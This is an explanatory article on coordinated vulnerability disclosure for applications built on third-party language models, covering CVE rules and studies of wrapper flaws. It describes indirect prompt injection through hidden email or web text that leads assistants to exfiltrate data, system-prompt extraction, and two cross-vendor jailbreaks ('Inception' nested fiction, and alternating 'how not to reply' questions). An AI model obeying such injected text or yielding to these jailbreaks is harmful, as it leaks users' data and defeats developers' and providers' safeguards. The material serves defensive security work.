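# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for applications built on third-party language models

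## What an LLM wrapper is and how software flaws are reported

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it only after an agreed or stated time. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) puts the history of CVD at about thirty years. For most of that time, it dealt with programs that one company wrote, numbered by version and shipped to its users.

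An LLM wrapper is a product whose main function comes from a large language model (LLM) that another company runs. An LLM is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The wrapper uses the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The company or person that builds and ships the wrapper is the application developer, and the company that trains or serves the model is the model provider. A researcher who finds a flaw in a wrapper may not know whether it counts as a vulnerability or which of the two to tell, and the two may disagree about who should repair it.

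### One request, step by step

For example, a small firm might build an assistant that drafts and sends email, and pay a large provider to use its model. A user opens a message from a customer and asks the assistant for a polite reply accepting a meeting on Thursday.

1. The user types the request. Its wording is the user's own, and the user has no further say until a draft appears.
2. The wrapper's code puts the system prompt in front of the request. These are the developer's standing instructions: keep to email, write in a business tone, do not reveal this text. The developer writes them and can change them at any hour. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), a study of the small applications that people build inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, describes such instructions as the core asset of an LLM application.
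3. The code fetches the customer's message, perhaps with earlier ones from the same thread, and adds it to the rest. The developer decides what to fetch. The words, however, come from the customer, who is neither user, developer nor provider. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text here.
4. The code joins all this into one request, names a model, chooses some settings and sends the request to the provider's API. The developer controls everything up to the moment of sending. From then on the provider does, including which model actually stands behind the name.
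5. The model produces its output. The provider controls the model's training and any filters around it. The developer can influence the output through wording and settings but cannot alter the model itself.
6. The developer's code acts on the output. It may only render a draft on the screen. It may also pass the output to a tool, a function for sending, searching or deleting mail that the developer has connected to the model. The developer decides which tools exist, what they may touch and whether the user has to approve each action.

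In the last step, the developer supplies the tools but does not fully control their use, because the model's output determines when the code uses them. According to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, the model in the ChatGPT applications starts calls to outside services based on the instructions, the description of the service and the user's query.

The tools an application gives a model also affect how much harm a failure can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model that only emits text, where a failure means unsafe content or misinformation, from an application that gives the same model access to files, email or databases. In such an application, a failure in generating text can have effects in the outside world. For example, if an assistant can only draft emails, the user can delete a bad one, but an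 assistant that can send mail without asking could deliver it to someone's inbox.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is direct when the user types the text. For example, a user of the email assistant might word a request so that the model prints the system prompt, which the developer had told it to keep hidden. The user is then the attacker, and the developer bears most of the harm. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains direct injection to businesses with a very similar example, in which the attacker types into a chat box.

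In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instructions arrive in content that the application reads. Suppose the customer is the attacker and writes a message that tells the model, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to find the user's recent invoices and send them to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the message, the code fetches it in step 3, and the mail tool sends the invoices in step 6. The user has done nothing unusual and may notice nothing. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a milder example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV so that an automated screening system approves it.

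A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its provider trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get the email assistant to write a threatening letter even though the provider trained the model not to write threats. A jailbreak breaks a provider's rule that would exist without the wrapper, whereas a prompt injection breaks a rule set by the developer. One input can do both, since a user may first have to bypass the developer's instruction to write only business email and then overcome the model's trained refusal.

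Injection is possible because the model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the system prompt, the user's request and the customer's message, and the model computes a likely next token from all of it. Developers can label the parts, and providers train models to give the developer's part more weight. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and no separate mechanism forces the model to treat the customer's message only as data.

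Engineers have met this problem before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A new system introduced in the 1980s fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the typed text apart, whatever the text contains.

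David C doubts that anyone will find an equivalent for language models, because a model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data, so a fix has no such distinction to enforce. He bases this on how current models work and presents it as a strong possibility, not a certainty. He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The email assistant fits this term well because it has the user's permission to send mail, and the customer uses that permission through hidden text. In his view, the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

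### How disclosure works for ordinary software

For comparison, an older product, such as a mail program that runs on the user's own computer, might mishandle a certain kind of malformed attachment, so that opening one lets an attacker run commands. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long handled such cases. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, describes what should happen next. CERT/CC defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and the attachment flaw clearly qualifies.

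The process starts when a researcher notices the crash, works out its cause and saves the attachment that triggers it. She then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with the attachment, the version number and the steps to reproduce the crash. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes information between the parties. CERT/CC advises vendors to presume that someone who reports a flaw this way means well.

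The vendor then validates the report. An engineer opens the same attachment in the same version and looks for the same crash. Many reports fail at this stage because they are too vague to reproduce or describe a flaw the vendor already knows about. If the report is valid, the vendor ranks it against its other work, then writes and tests a fix, which the researcher may check. This work also happens in private. The OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes preparing a place for confidential patches in its set-up steps for maintainers.

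The flaw also receives a public identifier, so that people can refer to it unambiguously. The vendor then publishes an advisory, which names the affected versions and the remedy, and the researcher often publishes her own account. CERT/CC counts installing the fix as a further phase, since a patch protects only users who have installed it.

Two international standards cover how vendors should respond to reported vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) covers receiving reports and publishing information about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers processing the reports and fixing the flaws, which happens between those two steps. ISO/IEC has marked 29147 for revision and has a working draft of a new 30111 whose title covers disclosure as well as handling.

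#### The embargo and the 90 days

The parties keep quiet about the flaw between the report and the advisory. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines an embargo as an informal agreement not to publish information about a vulnerability, including working attack code, until some future time. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, an embargo is not a binding contract with penalties. The parties can renegotiate it, and once it expires they may publish what they like. CERT/CC suggests that a vendor who finds the proposed date too early should usually accept it and then ask for a later one, because even a short embargo is usually better than none. If the flaw becomes public by some other route, CERT/CC considers the embargo moot and wants everyone to publish what advice they have.

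The customary disclosure deadline is 90 days. The best-known version is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, both Google's and other companies'. A vendor has 90 days from the team's notice to release a patch. If it meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has asked for a grace period of up to 14 days and can finish the patch in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

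No authority imposes these numbers. The CVE Program, which issues the public identifiers, leaves the choice of disclosure policy to its participants.

#### Identifiers, types and scores

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability gets a CVE ID and a CVE Record that describes it. The programme authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign these IDs, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software companies that cover their own products. The programme calls these companies "suppliers". It revised its detailed assignment rules in August 2026.

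A CNA of last resort can assign an ID where no other CNA covers the product or the responsible one does not act. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs one, typically does so when the supplier has no CNA or when someone has successfully disputed a CNA's decision. It does not coordinate the disclosure, which remains the responsibility of the discoverer and the supplier.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw, so the attachment bug can carry the same label as thousands of others with the same cause. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

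### Where wrappers strain the process

The mail program had one responsible vendor. CVD has also handled products that contain other companies' parts, though not always smoothly. The common problems listed in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* include flaws that affect unknown downstream vendors and incompatible disclosure policies among vendors. Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for a recurring delay in which the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that build on the component have not yet shipped it.

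In those cases the parties can usually find the faulty code, and someone owns it. But here the hidden text in the customer's email passes through the developer's retrieval code, the provider's model and the developer's mail tool, and a change to any of them might have stopped the invoices from being sent. There may be no mistake in the ordinary sense in anyone's code, so each company can blame the other with some justification.

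CVD also assumes that software has distinct, unchanging versions. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must identify at least one affected product, by details such as names, versions and dates, and should identify the versions that contain the fix. This is easy for the mail program, where version 4.1 has the flaw and 4.2 does not. The email assistant, however, may have no version number that users can see. The developer can rewrite the system prompt at any time, and the provider can update the model without changing its name. Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that most consumer models sat behind closed APIs, with versions that end users could not see.

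Any hosted service, meaning software that runs only on the vendor's servers, has the same difficulty, and the CVE Program has a tag for records about such products. A wrapper also depends on a second company, the model provider, which makes changes on its own schedule, so even a precise version number from the developer would not be enough to determine how the product behaved on a given day.

The assumption of reproducible behaviour fits language models least well. The malformed attachment crashes version 4.1 every time, but a language model usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same injected text may work on one try and fail on the next. If it works three times in ten and the tries are independent, an engineer who tests the report five times has about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of never seeing it work, and may close a correct report as invalid. The researcher cannot easily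 prove later that the report was correct because, as Cattell and colleagues note, the problem is no longer reproducible once the vendor has fixed it, and outsiders have no old version to test.

Cattell and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to people expecting such systems to make mistakes. A useful report about a spam filter describes an easily repeated way past it, not just one message that got through. By the same standard, a single transcript in which the assistant misbehaved is weak evidence. An engineer could test against a report that gives the number of attempts and successes, and the date and settings of each attempt, but only until either company changes its part of the product.

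## The flaws researchers find in wrappers, and how common they are

The email assistant could leak a user's invoices because the developer left the database of past conversations open to anyone on the internet, or because a customer's hidden text led the model to send the invoices out. A flaw is conventional if the attack would still work with the model switched off, as in the first case, and model-mediated if it would not, as in the second.

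Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They reserve the term "LLM-in-the-loop" for flaws that can't be exploited without involving a language model, and they note that many flaws in LLM software do not qualify. For example, a malicious file could make Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for language models, run an attacker's code while loading the file, before any model produced output. Security engineers studied that kind of flaw long before language models existed.

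Conventional flaws fit the disclosure process that worked for the mail program, because an engineer can usually reproduce them on the first try and find the faulty line. Random behaviour and shared responsibility complicate disclosure mostly for model-mediated flaws.

### Flaws that need no model

A wrapper identifies itself to the model provider with an API key, a secret string, and the provider bills the developer's account for every request that carries it. Some developers put the key inside the phone app or web page, where anyone who unpacks the code can copy it and run their own requests at the developer's expense. The usual remedy is to keep the key on the developer's server, which checks who is making each request, applies a usage limit and adds the key before passing the request on. The developer also has to cancel a leaked key, because copies of it still work after the app is updated.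 Even a key that was harmless when the developer published it can become sensitive, as happened with Google API keys that later gained access to the company's Gemini models.

Stored conversations are another weak point. Wrappers often keep chat logs in a hosted database, and a hurried developer may leave it readable without a password or set rules that let any visitor read every user's rows. An attacker then needs only the database's address to read the logs. The remedy is to require a login, let each user read only their own rows, and delete logs the product no longer needs.

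Runtime logs, in which a program records what it is doing, can expose the same material. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) looked for these leaks on model hubs, sites such as Hugging Face where people publish models and small applications that use them. Logs from 62 applications contained personal medical data, including patient histories, and logs from 138 contained credentials such as OpenAI API keys. The study also found secrets written directly into code, most often RSA private keys (662 instances), keys for the Chinese cloud service Aliyun (145) and keys for Hugging Face (125). On Replicate, another hub, it confirmed no leaked secrets in the logs of 3,772 applications, so the risk seems to depend a good deal on the platform. Some hub applications run their own models, so these are not strictly counts of wrappers.

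Missing authorisation means that the server does not check whether a user is allowed to see what they request, even if it checks that they have logged in. If the email assistant numbers its conversations and returns whichever one a request specifies, a user can read a stranger's conversation by changing the number. The server should check on every request that the conversation belongs to the user. *Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, describes a flaw of this kind in lobe-chat, an open-source chat application, where missing checks gave outsiders access to users' chats.

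Wrappers that fetch web pages for their users are also exposed to server-side request forgery (SSRF). A user can supply an address inside the developer's network, which the public cannot reach but the developer's server can. The usual remedy is to refuse to fetch internal addresses.

### Flaws that pass through the model

In a model-mediated flaw, the attacker's text enters the model, and the damage depends on what the wrapper does with the output. Ma and colleagues sorted 41 such flaws in open-source software by how the software used the output. In 20 of them, it ran the output as code.

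A program adds up a column of a thousand figures more reliably than a language model does, so an application that answers questions about spreadsheets may ask the model for a short program, run it and report the result. An attacker who can influence the program can run commands on the developer's server. Engineers call this remote code execution (RCE). The usual remedy is to run the program in an isolated environment without access to the network, API keys or other users' data.

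In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Tong Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) also found a few applications that ran the program in the user's own browser. This protects the server, but the first load is slow and the choice of libraries is limited. It protects the user less if the malicious instructions came from someone else's spreadsheet, since the code then runs close to the user's own data.

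In seven of the 41 cases, the application used the model's output as a database query. An application might turn "Which customers owe us money?" into SQL, the language of many databases, and an attacker might word a question so that the resulting query asks for every customer's bank details. Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, are not enough here because they protect a command the developer wrote in advance, and here the model writes the command. The developer can instead connect through a read-only database account limited to the rows the user may see.

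SQL injection can also occur in LLM software without involving a model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to model providers, cites CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the code a proxy uses to check API keys. The flaw is conventional because the attack would work even with the model switched off.

Another four cases involved the way an application displays output. Many wrappers turn the model's text into a formatted page with links and images. A browser loads an image by sending a request to the image's address, and that address can contain data. Injected text can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes part of a private email. The browser then sends that part to the attacker as soon as it displays the answer, without the user clicking anything. A link would leak the data only if the user followed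 it. The usual remedy is to load images only from approved sites, show the full address of outside links and strip active content from the output.

Seven more cases involve actions taken with the user's rights, such as the email assistant that sends invoices to a stranger. The usual remedy is to limit the assistant's tools. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need to be able to send it. If an assistant does need to send mail, the developer can require approval for each message on a screen that shows the real recipient and text. Ordinary code outside the model should also check that the user has permission for the action.

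The last three cases arose in code that parses the model's output or determines how it is used. One was in the part of vLLM, a program for running models, that reads a model's requests to use tools. The natural remedy is to strictly check the format and values of these requests.

### Tests on running applications

Two studies from 2023 tested attacks on finished applications. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Yi Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried existing injection techniques on ten commercial products, with partial success on only two. Some applications treated the user's text as material to analyse rather than a question to answer, and others imposed strict formats on input and output.

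The researchers then built a tool that adapts its attack to each application, and used it on 36 applications from an online directory, including the original ten. They tried five goals on each, among them revealing the system prompt, writing unrelated code and drafting spam, with five attempts per goal. They checked the results by hand and counted an application as vulnerable if any goal succeeded. By that standard, 31 were vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the finding, including Notion, whose product had more than 20 million users. Of the five applications that resisted the attacks, three used models specialised for a narrow task, one processed the output heavily before showing it, and one combined a language model with a text-to-speech model.

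The figure of 31 out of 36 supports only limited conclusions. The team chose working products that anyone could use without joining a waiting list, so the sample was not random. All the attacks were direct, meaning that none came through a third party's email or web page. An attack could count as successful for as little as getting a writing tool to produce a sorting program. Attacks revealed the system prompt in 13 applications. The products date from 2023, and both models and applications have changed a lot since, so the rate is not an estimate for today.

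Getting an application to do unrelated work harms the developer, who pays for the model's output. Yi Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on Parea, a tool that rephrases users' questions to get better answers from ChatGPT. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related practice. They found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to LLM products as an API for other programs. They also cite a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a backend for coding tools.

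Of the 1,588 routes to a model that Hou and colleagues traced, 83.2 percent needed no cleverly worded prompts. They sent web requests directly to the product, copying those that its own app sends. More than half of the projects used the public chat sites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, which are not wrappers, so the study is better evidence about the technique than about how many wrappers are affected by it.

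The other 2023 study, by Tong Liu and colleagues, started with frameworks, the shared libraries from which developers assemble wrappers. Their program traced paths through a framework's source code, from the functions that developers call to functions that execute code. In 11 frameworks, they found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed RCE. Auto-GPT was the only framework in which they found none. It ran generated code inside an isolated container, though other researchers had earlier found a way out of the container. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The work led to 13 CVE IDs, six with a CVSS score of 9.8.

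The team then attacked 51 deployed applications and succeeded against 17, using RCE in 16 cases and SQL injection in one. Fourteen of the 17 would have let an attacker take full control of the server. The team had picked applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions, so the one-third success rate can't be generalized to all wrappers. The rate may be higher for wrappers that run a model's code, because 13 of the other 34 applications were malfunctioning and ten could not run code at all.

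### Counts of published flaws

By contrast, most of the flaws in advisories and CVE Records are conventional. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues selected 89 popular open-source applications that would be largely useless without a language model, along with three frameworks for running models locally. They collected the security advisories that these projects had published on GitHub up to June 2025. Of the 50 advisories they found, 21 concerned applications, and those came from only ten of the 89. The other 79 applications had published no advisories, but that does not prove they were secure.

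SSRF was the most frequent type in the applications, with six advisories. Five more concerned stored cross-site scripting, in which a site saves an attacker's script and runs it in other users' browsers. At least five others were failures to check identity or permissions. Only three of the 21 had consequences specific to language models, and all three came from ordinary missing checks. One leaked an access token for a local model, one exposed chats and one leaked an API key.

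The researchers also estimate that application flaws lasted a mean of 234 days, and a median of 41, before being fixed. These figures run from the release of the vulnerable version to the release of the repaired one, so they include the time before anyone noticed the flaw. For five of the 17 repaired flaws, the advisories gave no start date, so the researchers assumed the flaw dated from the project's first release. Both figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast developers respond to reports.

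Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) made a larger count in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, covering January 2025 to January 2026. They searched GitHub's advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" and found 295. Code injection was the most common CWE type, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of data, with 22 each. They found no new type of coding error specific to language models.

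That finding partly reflects how advisories are labelled. If injected text makes a model write a harmful program and the wrapper runs it, the flaw is labelled "code injection", just as if an attacker had typed the program into a form. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues therefore drew 100 advisories at random from those about LLM packages or their usual supporting software. They labelled each by hand with one or more risk categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Prompt injection applied to 18 advisories, and "excessive agency", meaning that the model had more power than it should, applied to 20. The most common category, applied to 44, was "supply chain", which covers weak components, plugins and tools around the model.

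Ma and colleagues applied a stricter test. They gathered 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components from huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five researchers then traced how an attacker would exploit each one. They judged 116 to be related to LLMs, but only 41 of those, or 1.4 percent of the total, required a model to exploit. They left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be somewhat higher. Of these 41 flaws, 51.2 percent were rated critical, a larger share than among the other flaws, though the paper's abstract and main text disagree about how much larger.

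In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of cooperating AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes. About 1.57 percent of the records concerned AI, with 1.05 percent describing traditional flaws in the AI supply chain and 0.52 percent describing adversarial AI, meaning attacks on the behaviour of the AI itself. The two AI classes cover every kind of AI, including image classifiers. The agents could use only what the records mention, and Maugeri recommends that future work also use full advisories.

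In both studies, about two thirds of the AI-related flaws were conventional (75 of 116 for Ma and colleagues, and 1.05 out of 1.57 percent for Maugeri). The agreement may be partly luck, since the definitions differ and the samples probably overlap. Still, published reports mostly describe conventional flaws, while attacking running products with injected text mostly turns up the other kind.

Growth in these counts should also be compared with growth in CVE Records overall. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and repair software flaws, the total number of CVE Records more than doubled in 2026. If CVE Records for LLM applications only doubled that year, their share of the total shrank.

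### Why CVE counts understate hosted wrappers

Nearly all the published flaws above concern software that people download. GitHub's advisories name a package and a range of affected versions, so users can check whether they have one of them installed. A hosted wrapper has no package to check. Its developer can repair the server in an afternoon without customers having to do anything, so there is little practical pressure to publish a record. Some hosted products do get CVE IDs, such as EmailGPT, an email-writing service, but the lack of one doesn't show that a hosted wrapper has had no flaws.

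The studies' own methods widen the gap. Ma and colleagues started from a list of open-source components. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues searched the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's database of CVE Records, but set the results aside. Most of the results duplicated advisories they already had, and some of the rest concerned closed commercial products, which their study did not cover. They warn that their findings may not hold for commercial applications.

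The attacks of 2023 show how flaws in hosted products can be hard to trace in public records. Every CVE ID that Tong Liu and colleagues list belongs to a framework. They list none for the 17 deployed applications they broke into, even though 14 of those would have let an attacker take control of the server. Yi Liu and colleagues named only Notion, Parea and Writesonic, the three products whose vendors had both acknowledged the flaw and agreed to publication. The other 28 susceptible applications appear under aliases, so outsiders can't match them to any records that may exist.

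A single CVE ID can also stand for many affected products. When Tong Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable framework functions, they found 453 repositories that mentioned them. Not all of these were live applications, and some may have used the functions safely. But a count of CVE IDs would have included a handful of framework flaws and none of the wrappers built on them. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) found a similar concentration, with 124 CVE IDs in 11 projects for logging and operating LLM systems and four in plugins and tools that let models call other software.

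Some kinds of flaw may also be missing from advisories because people do not report them or vendors do not accept them. Shifat and colleagues found no leaked system prompts among their 100 advisories, and suggest that this may be because leaks go unreported rather than because they do not happen. In the 2023 tests, system prompts leaked from 13 of the 36 applications. The samples are too different to compare directly, but leaks were common enough in the tests that advisories are probably missing some.

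Nobody knows how large the shortfall is. To measure it, researchers would have to test a representative sample of hosted wrappers, report what they found and later check how many of the confirmed flaws had received a CVE ID.

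## When a model's unwanted behaviour counts as a vulnerability

A chat database without a password is clearly a vulnerability, but a model's unwanted behaviour is harder to classify. A shop's chatbot that writes a poem on request and an email assistant that sends invoices to a stranger both act against their developers' instructions, but only the second looks like a security problem. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability and sets rules for applying that definition. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must follow these rules before they assign an ID.

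### The CVE Program's definition

The definition has two clauses. The impact clause defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The policy clause defines it as any group of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy clause is close to CERT/CC's own definition.

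Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people allowed to have it. Integrity means that nobody changes data without permission, and availability means that the product keeps working for its users. The email assistant that sends out invoices harms confidentiality. If the hidden text made it alter the user's calendar instead, it would harm integrity.

A security policy is a rule about who may see or do what. It is explicit if the developer has written it down, for example by promising on a help page that the assistant will send nothing without approval. It is implicit if users would take it for granted, like the rule that the assistant must not follow instructions in a stranger's email. Many of a developer's instructions have nothing to do with security. For example, a model that answers in slang when told to write in a business tone has broken an instruction but not a security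 policy.

The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a flaw must satisfy both clauses or only one. The ambiguity rarely matters, because under rule 4.1.2 a violation of security policy is one kind of security impact, as are an increase in an attacker's access and a decrease in availability.

A behaviour can meet the definition without a mistake in the code, an attack that works on every attempt, or a known remedy. An attacker can still exploit an injection that succeeds three times in ten. CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, and they must not base their decision solely on the type of technology, including AI.

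### Weaknesses, exploits, safety flaws and abuse

A weakness is a type of flaw, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular product. MITRE (2024) added an entry covering prompt injection to the CWE catalogue, so the weakness behind the invoice leak has a standard name. The vulnerability is that the email assistant sends out invoices when a customer's message contains hidden instructions to do so. That message is the exploit, the input that takes advantage of the vulnerability. A researcher who submits ten wordings of the message has probably found only one vulnerability, though each wording is a separate exploit.

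A safety flaw is harmful, false or biased output that involves no breach of security. For example, the assistant might draft an unprovoked insult to a customer. An abuse risk is the chance that someone will use a product for a bad purpose while it works as its developer intended. A fraudster could use the same assistant to write convincing scam messages. Either problem can do more damage than a minor vulnerability, so the label is a poor guide to how serious a problem is.

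### Three rules for deciding

Three of the Program's rules are directly relevant to language models. None is absolute, because the Program defines "should not" as "not recommended", and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA.

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. This excludes most cases in which a model simply fails to follow instructions.

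Rule 4.1.6 covers inherently imperfect defences, such as spam filters. Getting past one should not count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule is about detection and techniques that make exploitation harder, so it applies to a model's trained refusals only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because the provider trains the model to recognise certain requests and knows that some will get through. If David C is right that models will probably never separate instructions from data reliably, a developer's instruction to ignore commands in incoming mail is also an imperfect defence.

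However, rule 4.1.6 concerns only the bypass. If a virus gets past a scanner and then exploits a flaw in a mail program, the mail program still has a vulnerability. Similarly, getting the email assistant to obey hidden text may not count as a vulnerability by itself, but if the assistant then sends private files to a stranger without asking, it has a security problem that the rule does not exclude.

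Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when conditions around a product change. The Program's examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers made insecure, and protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted. Loading images from any web address may be similar. It was a modest privacy problem in an ordinary chat window, but it became a way to steal data once injected text could make a model write the address.

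The supplier can also settle a doubtful case by deciding that its own product has a vulnerability, because under rule 4.1.1 other CNAs should then agree. No equivalent rule applies when a supplier denies that its product has one.

### Five cases

#### A shop's chatbot writes off-topic text

A user asks a shop's chatbot for a sorting program, and it writes one. The user has not seen anyone else's data or gained control over the shop's systems, so this is not a vulnerability under rule 4.1.2. It is a mild form of abuse, because the shop pays for the extra output.

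Under the CVE Program's Rule 4.1.5, using up a product's resources by brute force should not count as a vulnerability, but a failure to implement common defences against it may. A chatbot with no usage limit could therefore qualify if strangers can run up a large bill through it. The 2023 tests by Yi Liu and colleagues used a looser standard, under which an application could count as vulnerable just for writing code unrelated to its purpose.

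#### A user extracts the system prompt

In the most doubtful of the five cases, a user gets the model to print instructions that the developer told it not to reveal. The developer wanted the text kept confidential, and for some wrappers it is the most valuable thing the company owns. But telling a model to keep a secret is an imperfect defence, and a prompt that only sets the tone and the permitted topics gives an attacker no new access.

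Whether a leaked prompt counts as a vulnerability should depend on what it contains. If the prompt includes a password or another customer's details, the leak has an obvious security impact. If it holds only ordinary instructions, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could reasonably reject the report under CNA rule 4.1.2, though the developer can still call the leak a vulnerability in its own product.

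The model may also have made up a plausible system prompt. A researcher can check by repeating the extraction in several new conversations and comparing the results. Matching text is good evidence that the prompt is real, but not proof. The developer can confirm it by comparing the text with the original.

#### A web page makes an assistant send out its user's data

A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the assistant send the user's private data to an attacker. This meets both clauses of the definition because the attacker has breached confidentiality and the user never agreed to let the assistant follow instructions from the page.

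*HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes flaws of this kind in ChatGPT, including with the GPT-5 model. The researchers found that attackers could take private information from users' stored memories and chat history, sometimes when the victim had only asked a question.

Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, that such cases typically get no CVE ID because they concern a system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that a vendor can patch. CNAs may work this way, but the rules give little support for it. The policy clause explicitly covers behaviours, and an ID does not depend on a patch.

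#### A chatbot invents a refund policy

If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returns and it promises a refund the shop does not offer, that is an error, or a safety flaw, rather than a vulnerability. It can cost the customer or the shop money, but nobody has attacked anything. The shop's records are unchanged, so there is no loss of integrity in the security sense.

Either of two small changes would make this behaviour a vulnerability. An attacker might plant text in a product review that makes the chatbot give other customers a false policy. Or the chatbot might have a tool for paying refunds, and a user might persuade it to pay one they were not entitled to. In both cases, someone exploits the product to do something the shop's rules forbid.

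#### One jailbreak works on many vendors' models

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two methods that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' services. In the first, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the model acts as if it had no safety rules. In the second, the user asks how the model should not reply to a request and then moves back and forth between forbidden questions and normal ones. CERT/CC lists eight services as vulnerable to Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all of them except Meta AI as vulnerable to the second method.

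CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. An attacker could use them to get instructions for making weapons, phishing emails or malware. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April.

The note reports that various affected vendors had supplied statements and altered their services, but it prints a statement only from DeepSeek and records none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made up the "system prompt" in the example, so no information had leaked, and called the attack a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek's entry for Inception reads "Not Affected", although CERT/CC names it among the affected services. DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak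 worked, so it seems to have meant that the jailbreak was not a vulnerability.

OpenAI had been less strict about terms a few months earlier. In a CERT/CC note on another ChatGPT jailbreak, Cullen wrote that OpenAI had mitigated "this vulnerability" and quoted a spokesperson who counted jailbreaks among "exploits".

CERT/CC and DeepSeek disagree partly about whether a provider's content rules are a security policy. If they are, a jailbreak violates that policy. But the rules mostly protect people outside the product from what a user might do with the output, and a jailbreak alone doesn't give the user anyone else's data. DeepSeek's view therefore fits the CVE rules better. Rule 4.1.6 has an exception for defences that are "fundamentally ineffective", and one could argue that it covers a defence that fails in the same way on eight services. But if vendors could block these jailbreaks by altering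 their services, the defence was weak, not useless. CERT/CC's work was worthwhile either way, because a researcher who has to tell seven vendors about one finding needs a coordinator.

### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

So far, "product" has meant the whole service that a user sees. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE ID should almost never be attached to the model. NVIDIA compares a model to a database under SQL injection. The database runs the attacker's query as designed, and the vulnerability is in the application that let the query through.

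The argument rests on four premises:

1. CVE IDs exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix.
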